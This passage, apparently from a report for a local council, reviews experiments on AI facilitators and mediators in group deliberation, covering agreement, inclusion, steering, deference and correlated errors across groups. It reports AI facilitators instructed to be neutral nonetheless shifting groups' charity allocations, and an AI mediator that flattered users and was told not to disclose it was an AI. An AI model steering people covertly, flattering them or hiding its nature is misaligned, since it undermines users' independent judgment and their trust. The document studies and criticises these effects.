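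For example, two minutes into an online meeting, two residents might be arguing about speed bumps while the woman with the carer has written nothing. The model might score a summary at 40, a challenge at 20 and a nudge at 80, and so draft a message asking for her view. If she comments first, the message isn't sent.

What the system looks for depends on its instructions. Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two common designs in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. One was a summariser. Its instructions were to restate viewpoints, point out shared themes and tensions, and suggest next steps, but never to propose figures or add ideas of its own. The other, which the researchers call principles-based, was a fault-finder. It was supposed to speak only when it saw one of six faults:

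- Members are putting in little effort.
- The discussion has drifted off topic.
- One or two people are dominating.
- The group has agreed quickly without giving reasons.
- The group is stuck between two options.
- Members give reasons but don't respond to each other's.

Each fault came with a remedy, such as inviting a quiet member to speak or asking whether everyone really agrees.

Two of the published transcripts show the difference. In one, the summariser opened the discussion by asking for proposals on how to divide a donation. After 75 seconds, when three people had each favoured a different charity, it listed their priorities and asked for their reasons. It summarised twice more, then stayed quiet while one member proposed a split and another accepted it, seconds before time ran out. In the other transcript, three people posted their splits with little comment. The fault-finder asked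 what had influenced them, invited them to respond to each other and asked what they thought of one member's suggestion. When time ran out, the group broadly agreed on which charity mattered most but had not settled on any figures.

The fault-finder recorded a fault 1,682 times across the experiment and no fault 1,295 times. The most common fault was agreement without reasons, recorded 636 times. In response, the system selected a check on whether the agreement was real in 525 cases and a request for reasons in only 63. These diagnoses are the system's own and may be wrong, but they suggest that a facilitator designed to catch premature agreement will often just ask people to confirm it, which may not help someone who is reluctant to object.

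### Dividing $7,200 among charities

Parisi and colleagues ran two experiments in November 2025 with 879 people in groups of three. The groups helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided money among three of the charities, discussed the division in a five-minute text chat, and then privately divided the money again. The group's allocation was the average of its members' final splits, and groups that agreed more had more influence on where the money went.

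The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all fast commercial models given the same brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each group had one round with the summariser, one with the fault-finder and one with no facilitator, in random order.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha (*α*), a statistic that is 1 when people agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. They converted it to a score between 0 and 100:

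score = (300*α* + 100) ÷ 4

An alpha of 0.6, for example, gives a score of 70. The table shows averages from the second experiment.

| | No facilitator | Summariser | Fault-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Members' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Facilitator's messages per discussion | 0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
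| Facilitator's words per discussion | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in members' turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "Felt heard" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the fault-finder. Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference. Agreement rose slightly less in groups with the fault-finder than in groups without a facilitator, although the article describes the effects of facilitation as "consistently positive". Facilitators also had little room to increase agreement, because at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in perfect agreement.

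Participants nevertheless preferred the facilitated rounds when asked to compare all three at the end, and the preference was statistically significant. They didn't know which design they had seen, because the screen showed only labels such as "Facilitator 1". People who liked the summariser mentioned its recaps most often, and people who liked the fault-finder mentioned its questions. Those who preferred no facilitator typically said that their group already agreed or that the AI disrupted the discussion.

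This preference did not show up in the ratings people gave immediately after each round, when satisfaction with the outcome averaged 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the preference may reflect novelty. People who cared more about how the money was divided were less likely to prefer the round without a facilitator, with a correlation of -0.32. The residents care a lot about their street, so they might welcome a facilitator more than the average participant did. However, the participants cared about charities, while the residents are concerned about access to their own homes.

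### Steering by repetition

The groups agreed about as much with a facilitator as without one, but what they agreed on sometimes differed. The average share for the Global Fund for Women, one of the nine charities, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the fault-finder than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. This counts as steering, because both facilitators had instructions to be neutral and nobody in the groups had chosen to let an AI reduce the fund's share.

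The money involved was small. Each group discussed the fund in one of its three rounds, and each facilitator was present in about a third of those rounds. If one ignores the extra weight for groups that agreed more, the two shifts together cost the fund about 1% of the money the second experiment controlled, or roughly $65 out of $6,281. The same percentages would matter more in a city's budget.

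Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They compared the averages with Welch's t-test and mention no correction for testing nine charities. With two facilitators, that makes eighteen comparisons, and about one would probably reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. The result for the women's fund is stronger, with a reported p-value below 0.001. That value would still be below 0.018 after the strict Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by the number of comparisons.

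A more serious problem is that three people who have just agreed on a split will give nearly the same answer. If the test treated their answers as independent, it overstated the amount of evidence. The article doesn't report whether the researchers allowed for this.

They also report that in the first experiment, Gemini raised an animal welfare charity's share relative to groups without a facilitator. But every discussion in that experiment had a facilitator, so the comparison must involve people from elsewhere, presumably the second experiment. This result is weaker evidence than the one for the women's fund.

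The researchers suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating what members had said. If one person proposes an unusual split and the facilitator restates it, the figures become more prominent and may seem more legitimate. Psychologists call a number that pulls later judgments towards it an anchor. In one transcript from the first experiment, a member suggested giving two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but said they could "definitely change". The facilitator restated both splits, then asked the group several times whether it was comfortable with the 50/50/0 split, and everyone accepted.

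The group might have reached that result without the facilitator. The member who had started at 40, 40 and 20 offered to move to 50 and 50 before the facilitator proposed it, and the facilitator asked whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans.

Repetition also can't fully explain the result for the women's fund. If a facilitator repeats unusually high proposals as often as unusually low ones, individual groups will move in both directions but the average should change little. The average would fall only if the unusual proposals mostly gave the fund less, or if the facilitators repeated the low ones more. If summaries caused the shift, the summariser should have had the larger effect, but the fault-finder did. Perhaps asking people to justify their choices favours charities whose work is easy to describe, though nobody has tested this explanation. In another transcript, from a discussion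 with no facilitator, one member found the women's charity "too vague".

There is therefore reasonable evidence that facilitators changed some allocations, but only suggestive evidence of how. A convenor should still take the possibility seriously, because participants would find it hard to notice. Suppose one resident mentions closing the street from eight in the morning, and the facilitator accurately repeats this in three summaries. The group may then vote unanimously for half past eight and feel that it has found a sensible compromise, although nobody else had wanted to start before ten.

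### Feeling included and being included

People who preferred a facilitator often said it had made the discussion more inclusive. This theme came up 90 times among those who preferred the summariser and 106 times among those who preferred the fault-finder. The article's abstract calls inclusivity the main reason for preferring AI facilitation, but this is true only when the two groups are combined. Those who preferred the summariser mentioned recaps more often (141 times), and those who preferred the fault-finder mentioned questions more often (134 times).

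The researchers measured how equally members took part by calculating the variance in the number of messages each member sent. If three members post seven, four and four messages, the variance is 2, and if each posts five, it is 0. The average was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the fault-finder. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The average rating for "felt heard" didn't rise either.

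Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The term may be too strong, because even without a facilitator, turns were fairly even and people felt heard, so there was little exclusion to correct. Counting messages also misses some of what people mean by inclusion. A facilitator that asks the others to respond to a quiet member's only comment may do more for that person than two extra turns would. But the rating for feeling heard should have captured some of this, and it stayed the same, so participants credited the facilitators with a benefit that neither measure could detect.

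Members also posted one message fewer per discussion when either facilitator was present. In the first experiment, where the instructions included nothing about brevity, Gemini wrote 82% of all the words in its discussions, GPT-5 mini 85% and Claude Haiku 65%. Participants preferred the two wordier models, and rated Haiku much lower for making the discussion productive, at 3.1 out of 5 against 4.1 and 4.2. They felt slightly more heard with Haiku, at 4.3 against 4.1, but ratings varied so much between people that this difference could easily be chance. A council that chose the facilitator participants preferred could end up with one that writes most of the discussion.

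The article also makes the stronger claim that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced the results, which would mean that steering and perceived legitimacy rose together. But the questionnaire in the appendix has no question about trust or fairness. Its questions cover satisfaction, feeling heard and how well the group worked together, none of which improved with a facilitator. Participants also rated whether the AI made the discussion more productive, and both designs averaged 4.0, although the fault-finder shifted the women's fund more.

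The claim seems to rest on people's preference for facilitated rounds and their favourable comments. Neither is a measure of trust, since someone may prefer a meeting with a chair because it takes less effort. The experiment does show that people can like a facilitator that may be influencing their decision, which is worrying in itself.

### When members know different things

Members of the charity groups all had the same information and few conflicts of interest. A facilitator may be more useful when members each know something the others need. Córdova and colleagues tested this with 414 people in groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. Each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best candidate only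 by sharing information.

Groups like these tend to discuss what every member already knows. Without a facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With an AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, they did so in 26 of 46 (56.5%). The figure was the same when each member had a private AI facilitator instead. The AI had no access to the facts about the candidates, so it couldn't have guided the groups to the answer.

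Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, got a less encouraging result from a similar task. 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Each group had an AI facilitator, a human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. The AI got the least engaged members to contribute more, and groups shared more information as a result. But neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly changed the final decision. Córdova and colleagues suggest their facilitator did better because it targeted three known problems and spoke when it judged the group needed help. But it also used a newer model, and the tasks differed, so the reason remains uncertain.

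Members of the hiring groups didn't notice the improvement. Those with a facilitator gave about the same ratings as those without one for how well the discussion flowed, whether members respected each other and whether they had weighed the options. Inequality in how much people wrote was also similar. In the charity experiment, by contrast, people liked the facilitator but it brought no measurable benefit. In both experiments, participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the facilitator worked.

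Participants rated the facilitator that wrote to everyone higher than the private one on all eight questions about the AI, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. One person with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". This preference fits procedural justice research on neutrality. If participants can read everything the facilitator tells the others, they can judge for themselves whether it treats everyone alike. A private prompt may be easier for someone who is shy, but the other participants have to trust that it is fair.

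The question of whether to close a street has no correct answer, unlike the choice of the candidate with the best record. But the residents also each know different things, such as when the carer comes and whether the shop's suppliers could arrive earlier. A facilitator that brings out these facts could improve the recommendation without favouring any side.

### Comparisons with human mediators

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators recruited online and with no mediator. In the study, 164 participants played a seller in an angry dispute with a customer over a basketball jersey. An AI always played the customer. The two sides argued about a refund, their hostile reviews of each other and who should apologise.

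The AI mediator rated from 1 to 10 how much the dispute needed its help, and wrote a message when the rating was above 7. Both the AI and the human mediators could see what each side most wanted. The AI suggested a trade, such as an apology in return for removing a review, at 38% of its opportunities, while the human mediators did so at 7% of theirs.

With the AI mediator, 47.3% of disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 54.2% without a mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator, but these differences were not statistically significant. Some results suggested that the AI helped the two sides find better deals when their priorities differed enough to make such deals possible, though the effect on their combined gains narrowly missed statistical significance.

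The clearest result was that sellers' messages expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI intervened. The score for these emotions fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators had no significant effect. But a language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's judgments of anger and hardly at all with their judgments of fear. Calmer wording also may not mean that the sellers felt better treated. Most professional mediators in a survey that Hale and Gratch cite encourage people to express their emotions freely, and the woman with the carer may need her neighbours to see that she is angry.

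Hale and Gratch report outcomes, emotions and what the mediators wrote, but not whether the sellers thought the process was fair or trusted the mediator. The sellers found out in a debriefing afterwards which of the other parties had been AI. A council therefore can't learn from the experiment how people would react to a mediator they knew was an AI, or whether they would accept an unfavourable result from it.

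*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* did measure trust, but not in a live group discussion. Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus had students prepare for an imaginary dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Each student talked alone for eight to ten minutes with either an AI or a professional mediator. Trust rose by similar amounts with both in this small study. But the AI had instructions not to say it was an AI when introducing itself, though it would admit this if asked.

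The AI may have won some of that trust by agreeing with people. About 37% of its messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Students who had talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a professional rated them as 0.36 points less important. The AI could have been making its users feel better while hardening the positions that preparation is meant to soften.

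Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less and to question vague or unrealistic answers. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17%. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but the increase was no longer statistically significant. The samples are too small to establish that a less flattering mediator earns less trust, but the results give the council a reason not to treat rising trust as proof of good mediation, since flattery might also produce it.

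Stanford University's online deliberation platform provides evidence from a more realistic setting. Tessler and colleagues report that participants rated discussions with its automated moderator about as highly as those with human moderators on several questions, including whether the discussion had been valuable and whether the group had considered opposing arguments. The second question is close to what procedural justice researchers mean by voice. But it concerns the quality of the discussion, and someone who thinks the group considered her argument may still reject the decision.

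### Speaking less and saving figures for the end

Liu and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on when a facilitator should speak. After their first study, they had a language model write facilitation rules based on the transcripts and participants' comments. Another model compared the resulting interventions with earlier ones, and the system kept or dropped rules accordingly. It ended up with 53 rules, many of which cover when to stay silent. For instance, the facilitator should wait 30 to 45 seconds for an answer if one member has asked another a question, but it should respond at once if someone has misunderstood the task.

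In the second study, the facilitator using these rules spoke an average of 4.0 times per discussion, compared with 5.3 for the original version, and wrote 29% fewer words. Participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 out of 5, compared with 1.60) and felt about equally heard. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, and the studies took place at different times, so differences between the participants may also have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a facilitator can speak less often without making people feel less heard.

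A quiet AI facilitator also has drawbacks. In the second study, among people who had looked forward to the AI, those who ended up dissatisfied had seen it speak less often than those whose hopes it met. Groups that negotiated over money also made more arithmetic mistakes. The share of agreements that left some money undivided rose from 2.3% to 8.7%, though the increase was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The quieter facilitator may have let errors pass that the more talkative one would have caught.

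No schedule for when the facilitator speaks will suit everyone. When Liu and colleagues asked people which of two reactions was better at a given moment, pairs of judges agreed only 47% of the time, with ties allowed. An early version of the AI judge led the system to adopt a rule that the facilitator must speak after a fixed number of messages, which none of the human judges had recommended. The residents could decide how active they want the facilitator to be and tell it to stop when they want.

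One of the learned rules forbids the facilitator to give numerical examples or templates, because they act as anchors. A transcript from the charity experiment shows why this may be wise. Before anyone had stated a preference, GPT-5 mini offered the group three ready-made splits. One member picked one of them, and another later switched to a different one. The facilitator kept calculating new averages and asking people to accept them, and time ran out without an agreement. An average gives a split that someone picked from a list as much weight as one that someone has thought about, even though it looks neutral.

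Under another learned rule, the facilitator reads back the exact figures once the group has agreed on them. That could prevent the arithmetic mistakes without influencing the choice, which the group has already made. Before then, the facilitator can ask people about their reasons and leave the figures to them. If it has to list proposals, it should include all of them, say who made each one, and not keep returning to the same one. Liu and colleagues did not test whether such rules reduce steering, so the council should treat them as sensible precautions.

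At the residents' meeting, the facilitator might ask the shopkeeper why his deliveries can't finish by ten and invite the woman to say when her carer comes. It would let the residents propose any new closing times themselves. Once they had agreed on the hours, it would read them back so that anyone could correct a mistake before the vote.

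## Protecting participants' independent judgment

Suppose the shopkeeper arrives at the residents' meeting opposed to the closure and leaves saying he can accept it. Perhaps a neighbour pointed out that his wholesaler already delivers to a nearby bakery at eight. Perhaps he saw three people against him and didn't want a quarrel. Or perhaps the AI system's summary made the closure sound like the obvious answer, and he assumed the system knew better. The minutes would be the same in each case, but he would have used his own judgment only if the news about the wholesaler persuaded him.

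*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues) draws on two theories of why discussion changes minds. According to persuasive arguments theory, people shift because they hear more arguments for one side than for the other. According to social comparison theory, they move towards the group's norm because they think the group must be right or want it to accept them. People can also comply, agreeing aloud while privately disagreeing. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes compliance as immediate and usually temporary.

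The shopkeeper may sensibly defer to the council's engineer about traffic counts. But no engineer or AI system knows better than he does what he can afford to lose, so a convenor should worry most about deference on questions like that.

### Signs of a real change of mind

Private ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. The council could ask each resident to rate the closure from 1 to 7 before they see anything from the AI, again after they read its draft, and again after the discussion. If the shopkeeper privately rates it 2 and then votes for it, he is probably complying. If his private rating rises from 2 to 5, he has sincerely changed his mind, though perhaps because he trusted the AI. The timing of the rise helps show whether the AI's draft or his neighbours influenced him.

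The council can also ask what changed his mind and what would change it back. If the wholesaler was the reason, he should reconsider if he learns that the wholesaler can't come before eleven. Someone who deferred may be unable to name such a condition, or may only repeat the draft's wording. This test isn't decisive either, because articulate people can invent good reasons afterwards.

The persistence of a view is a third sign of independent judgment. Compliance tends to fade once the pressure ends, so a rating taken a month later can reveal it. But people can also keep a view they took from a machine, and new facts can give them good reason to drop one they had thought through.

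Finally, the council can check whether anyone ever rejects the AI's suggestions. If twenty groups accept every one, either the suggestions are remarkably good or people have stopped examining them. Asking every member to name one fault in the draft makes it easier to tell which, because members are then expected to object.

### Thinking with a chatbot before the meeting

People may find it easier to defend their views in a discussion if they have worked them out beforehand. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasters, police use of live facial recognition, or a work requirement for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

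Participants read a neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot, some answered the same questions in writing by themselves, and some watched an unrelated video. The groups then held a ten-minute text discussion without AI.

The chatbot was instructed to help people state their main reason, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was not allowed to praise or criticise anyone's position or to make it less extreme. One participant who favoured the work requirement told it that people who want help should be happy to contribute to society. The chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, and the participant admitted they had no idea. In the discussion that followed, this participant said the policy might unfairly hurt people too ill to work. They later lowered their rating of it from 5 to 4 out of 7,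 a small change whose reason is visible in the transcript.

A language model scored every relevant message on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to judge debates. The index gives points for justifying a position, respecting counterarguments and looking for compromise, among other things. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. There was no detectable difference between the writing groups and the video groups.

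The advantage over the video was 0.38 in groups whose members disagreed at the start, but there was almost none in groups without opposing views. In the latter, discussion made members' positions more extreme whichever task they had done. A council that recruits only like-minded residents therefore can't expect a chatbot to make up for the lack of disagreement.

The model's scoring is credible but far from perfect. On a sample of messages that people also rated, its total scores correlated with theirs at 0.70. The advantage over writing also fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers gave each member's messages equal weight.

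Li and colleagues collected private ratings at three points to see when people changed their minds. After talking to the chatbot, 30.1% had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% after writing and 17.4% after the video. During the discussion, the video groups moved more than the chatbot groups, by an average of 0.70 points compared with 0.55. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far (0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video). The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that talking to other people would have produced anyway.

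The researchers take the equal totals of opinion change as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people, but totals can't establish this because people can move equally far towards different conclusions. The lack of a detectable difference in the direction of change is better evidence. Still, three policies is a small sample, and the researchers warn that even a carefully neutral chatbot could unintentionally steer opinion.

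The experiment did not measure legitimacy. Participants answered questions about whether they felt heard and respected by the others, which is close to voice, but not about whether the process was fair or whether they would accept a result they disliked. The groups made no decision, so the experiment could not test whether the losing side would accept one.

Writing, which a council might offer to people who refuse AI, left participants slightly more extreme in their views (by 0.14 standard deviations) and less sure that they understood the policy (by 0.20) than the video did. Feeling less sure may be healthy, since many people overestimate how well they understand policies, but it did not improve the discussion. A clerk who asked the chatbot's questions in person might do better than a form, though the experiment did not test this.

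*Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two larger experiments with a similar chatbot and 5,000 participants in total. The chatbot used Socratic dialogue to prompt people to spell out arguments for their positions. In the first experiment, people with extreme views on restricting guns on mental health grounds became more moderate than those who wrote reflectively or had AI help with their emotions or grammar. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views moderated them, gave more to causes across the party divide and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

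Some results from these experiments suggest that participants exercised independent judgment. They felt as much in control as those who only had their grammar corrected, and they considered other perspectives more in their conversations. But their arguments did not improve, the effects lasted a month in only some cases, and the effects were strongest among people who had little confidence in their views and tended to follow political leaders. Such people may benefit most from a patient questioner but may also be the most likely to defer to one. Moderate views are not proof of independent judgment, because a person can reason carefully and reach an extreme view.

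### Comparing AI influence with human deliberation

A convenor could also judge an AI system by where it moves people's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the questionnaire again.

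The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Each of 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six language models, and rated the proposals again. About three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked about travel as a control.

Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points after the discussion for political questions and 1.30 points for questions about how chatbots should behave. The models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while chats about travel did not. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, and the models left it about the same. The overall spread of opinion fell in the polls and rose slightly after the AI conversations, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group.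 Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which an opponent in person is less likely to do.

The researchers argue that resembling these polls makes an AI's influence more acceptable, at least on first inspection. They call their benchmark procedural because people who disagree about tax can still agree that deliberative polling is a fair way to change minds. However, the benchmark compares only results. Suppose a poll raised average support for a proposal from 5.0 to 5.6 after people had heard both sides. A chatbot could match that result by inventing a statistic, or by telling users what the poll's participants had concluded and advising them to think the same. Neither method would give users the chance to weigh reasons from both sides, which is what made the poll's influence acceptable.

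A mismatch is no easier to interpret, because a model may know of evidence that appeared after the poll, and the experts who chose the briefing material may have had blind spots. Hewitt and colleagues accept both points. They also say that AI may change minds in a different way from deliberation even when it moves opinion in the same direction, and they advise against training models to match the polls.

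A match with the polls is therefore not enough to show that a model protects independent judgment, but the benchmark could still help convenors detect problems. Six of its twelve topics concern chatbots, and developers have an interest in what people think about those topics. If a model moved users towards looser rules for its own developer when poll participants had moved the other way, someone should find out why.

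Participants' impressions of the models would not have revealed such a problem. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 much less so, yet the two models' effects on opinion hardly differed. The council has no deliberative poll about the residents' street to use as a comparison, so it would need some groups to discuss the same question without AI.

### Disagreeing with people who have more power

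Speaking up is harder when someone in the group can punish it. For example, one of the three residents who favour the closure might own the flat that the woman with the carer rents. Lee and colleagues (not the team behind the Spliddit studies) set up a similar power imbalance with 96 Koreans in 24 groups of four. In each group, three people played senior staff and one played a junior. They discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire, with briefings that led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

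Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI system posted a counterargument to the majority's view every eight messages, usually as a question. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell whether an objection came from the AI or their colleague. The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

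| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and private relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Protecting dissent raised the juniors' satisfaction when the AI argued for itself and lowered it when the AI spoke for them. The seniors' ratings changed little in either case.

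The researchers had expected the relay to make juniors feel safer, but it did the opposite, and interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior then watched the group dismiss her argument and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers. This resembles the frustration effect Folger found among workers. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, and one complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal.

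Juniors were more satisfied when the AI offered counterarguments. One said that with the AI also objecting, "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group." But the researchers say the counterarguments left final decisions largely unchanged, and groups still chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time across the experiment. Juniors may have valued the more open discussion and not being alone in objecting, and both are worth having, but a convenor should notice that their satisfaction rose even though they usually didn't get the outcome they wanted.

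Only twelve juniors experienced each version of the AI, and they were acting out a role, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Even if the relay worked, it would be hard to defend on a real street, because it depends on the other members not knowing that some of the AI's words come from a neighbour, which breaks Leventhal's rule against deceit. It would also protect the woman poorly, because everyone would know who was worried about a carer's car. The council could instead tell the whole group that members may submit points anonymously, label these points as coming from a member, and warn the woman that her neighbours may guess which are hers.

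### Adding a missing viewpoint

Sometimes a group needs to hear a view that none of its members holds. Xia and colleagues built an AI system to supply such views, using a national survey of more than 12,000 people about Dutch climate policy. The system sorted respondents into typical profiles. During a discussion, it looked for a profile whose concerns nobody had raised, introduced that profile on a card, and presented objections with evidence from a document library. A second system summarised the discussion, identified common ground and suggested a compromise, much as many AI facilitators do.

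Sixteen master's students in Delft used two AI systems, one that sought common ground and one that added missing viewpoints. They discussed compulsory home insulation and similar energy measures with one system, and offshore wind power with the other. They talked in groups of four for fifteen minutes, and the AI posted a message every three minutes. Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned when the AI sought common ground, while most groups became more moderate when it added missing viewpoints.

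The students were also more satisfied when the system added missing viewpoints, and said they had learned more and better understood why others disagreed. But they felt no more respect or empathy for their opponents. They rated the system higher for bringing in new arguments than for making it easier to disagree with the group. An invented person on a card can supply an argument, but probably does little to relieve the pressure of disagreeing with three real people.

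With four groups, these results are only suggestive, and Xia and colleagues call them descriptive. The experiment also included no discussion without AI, so it can't show whether seeking common ground made polarisation worse or merely failed to prevent it. The concern is still plausible, because a system that summarises what a group has already said will repeat the majority's arguments more often, since more people made them. In the Habermas Machine experiments, too, majorities grew somewhat more often than minorities did.

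Whoever chooses the missing viewpoint gains some influence over the result. The system will push residents one way if it describes a cyclist who nearly died on a similar street, and the other way if it describes a bankrupt florist. The council could publish the list of viewpoints in advance and let residents add to it. It should also say that the people on the cards are composites, so that nobody mistakes them for real neighbours who have a vote.

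### One system for a hundred groups

These safeguards protect people within a single group. A different problem arises if the council sets up a hundred groups, one for each street, and gives them all the same AI system. If the system nudges every group slightly towards weekday closures and seventy groups recommend them, some of that agreement will have come from the system rather than from seventy separate judgments. The facilitators in the charity experiment seem to have had this kind of effect on the women's fund.

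Statisticians can express the loss as a number. Call a group's error the difference between what it recommended and what its members would have recommended without outside influences or accidents of the day. If *n* groups have independent errors with variance *v*, their average has an error variance of *v* ÷ *n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The groups then carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

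*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the groups' errors have a correlation of 0.1, 100 groups are worth about 9 independent ones (100 ÷ 10.9). Adding more groups barely helps, since at this correlation even ten thousand are worth fewer than ten. The 0.1 is hypothetical, because the experiments with AI mediators have not measured the correlation. The formula counts only shared errors, so if a hundred groups favour closures because closures are a good idea, their agreement does not reduce the number of independent groups they are worth.

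Using systems from several companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The six models in DeliberationBench also moved people's opinions in much the same way.

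Models that err alike don't necessarily make groups err alike, since members can ignore what a mediator writes. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors after the launch of ChatGPT and found none, though the test was too weak to detect a small effect. The similarity between AI models is also hard to measure, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of it can fall almost to zero when an analyst changes the definition of independence. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning the use of one algorithm everywhere based only on a quick analogy with farming, though they discuss the loss of the wisdom of crowds as an objection to that practice.

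The table shows what different arrangements would be worth under hypothetical correlations. It assumes that the council gives all 100 groups equal weight.

| Arrangement | Correlation between groups | Equivalent independent groups |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system for all | 0.1 | 9 |
| Four similar AI systems, 25 groups each | 0.1 with the same system, 0.08 with different ones | 11 |
| Four unrelated AI systems, 25 groups each | 0.1 with the same system, 0 with different ones | 29 |
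| One AI system for 50 groups, no AI for the other 50 | 0.1 among AI groups, 0 otherwise | 29 |
| One AI system that influences groups less | 0.02 | 34 |

In this example, reducing the AI's influence is the most effective way to protect members' independent judgment. The council can have members write down their views before the AI produces anything, vary the order in which different groups see the options, and stop the facilitator from proposing figures. Running some groups without AI is nearly as effective, provided they don't share another influence, such as a slanted briefing paper.

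If the AI pushed the groups on all 100 streets towards closing half an hour earlier, the council would see only that the groups agreed, apparently independently. The council could detect the AI's influence by comparing them with groups that had a different mediator or none.

### What the safeguards cost

Private ratings don't appear to reduce agreement or comfort. They take a few minutes, and nobody has to disagree in public. Talking with a reflective chatbot before the meeting also appears to have few drawbacks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, discussion narrowed the distance between a group's most opposed members by 0.56 points after the chatbot and 0.37 after the video, so preparing people to think for themselves did not stop them from converging. Most users also thought the chatbot was neutral and felt in control of the conversation, but it would still put off residents who object to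 AI.

Counterarguments that were openly AI-generated made the least powerful members more satisfied and did not noticeably bother the others. They might reduce agreement somewhat in a group of equals, where an objection is more likely to change the decision.

Presenting missing viewpoints probably reduces agreement. The Delft students were more satisfied with the missing viewpoints, but found the other system better at identifying common ground. A convenor who judges an AI system by how closely members agree at the end would therefore tend to choose the other system, which may be reinforcing the majority.

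Secretly relaying a member's dissent makes that member less comfortable. Unaided writing may also have small drawbacks, since it left people less sure of their understanding and slightly more extreme in their views, although the difference in extremity was gone by the end of the discussion.

Giving different groups different mediators makes their conclusions more independent, but it also means that two streets with the same dispute are treated differently, which is in tension with Leventhal's rule of consistency. The council can reduce this problem by assigning mediators at random and telling residents that it has done so. Each street then has the same chance of getting each mediator, though a street that dislikes its result may still wonder what it would have decided with a different one.

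## Presenting the decision to people who did not get what they wanted

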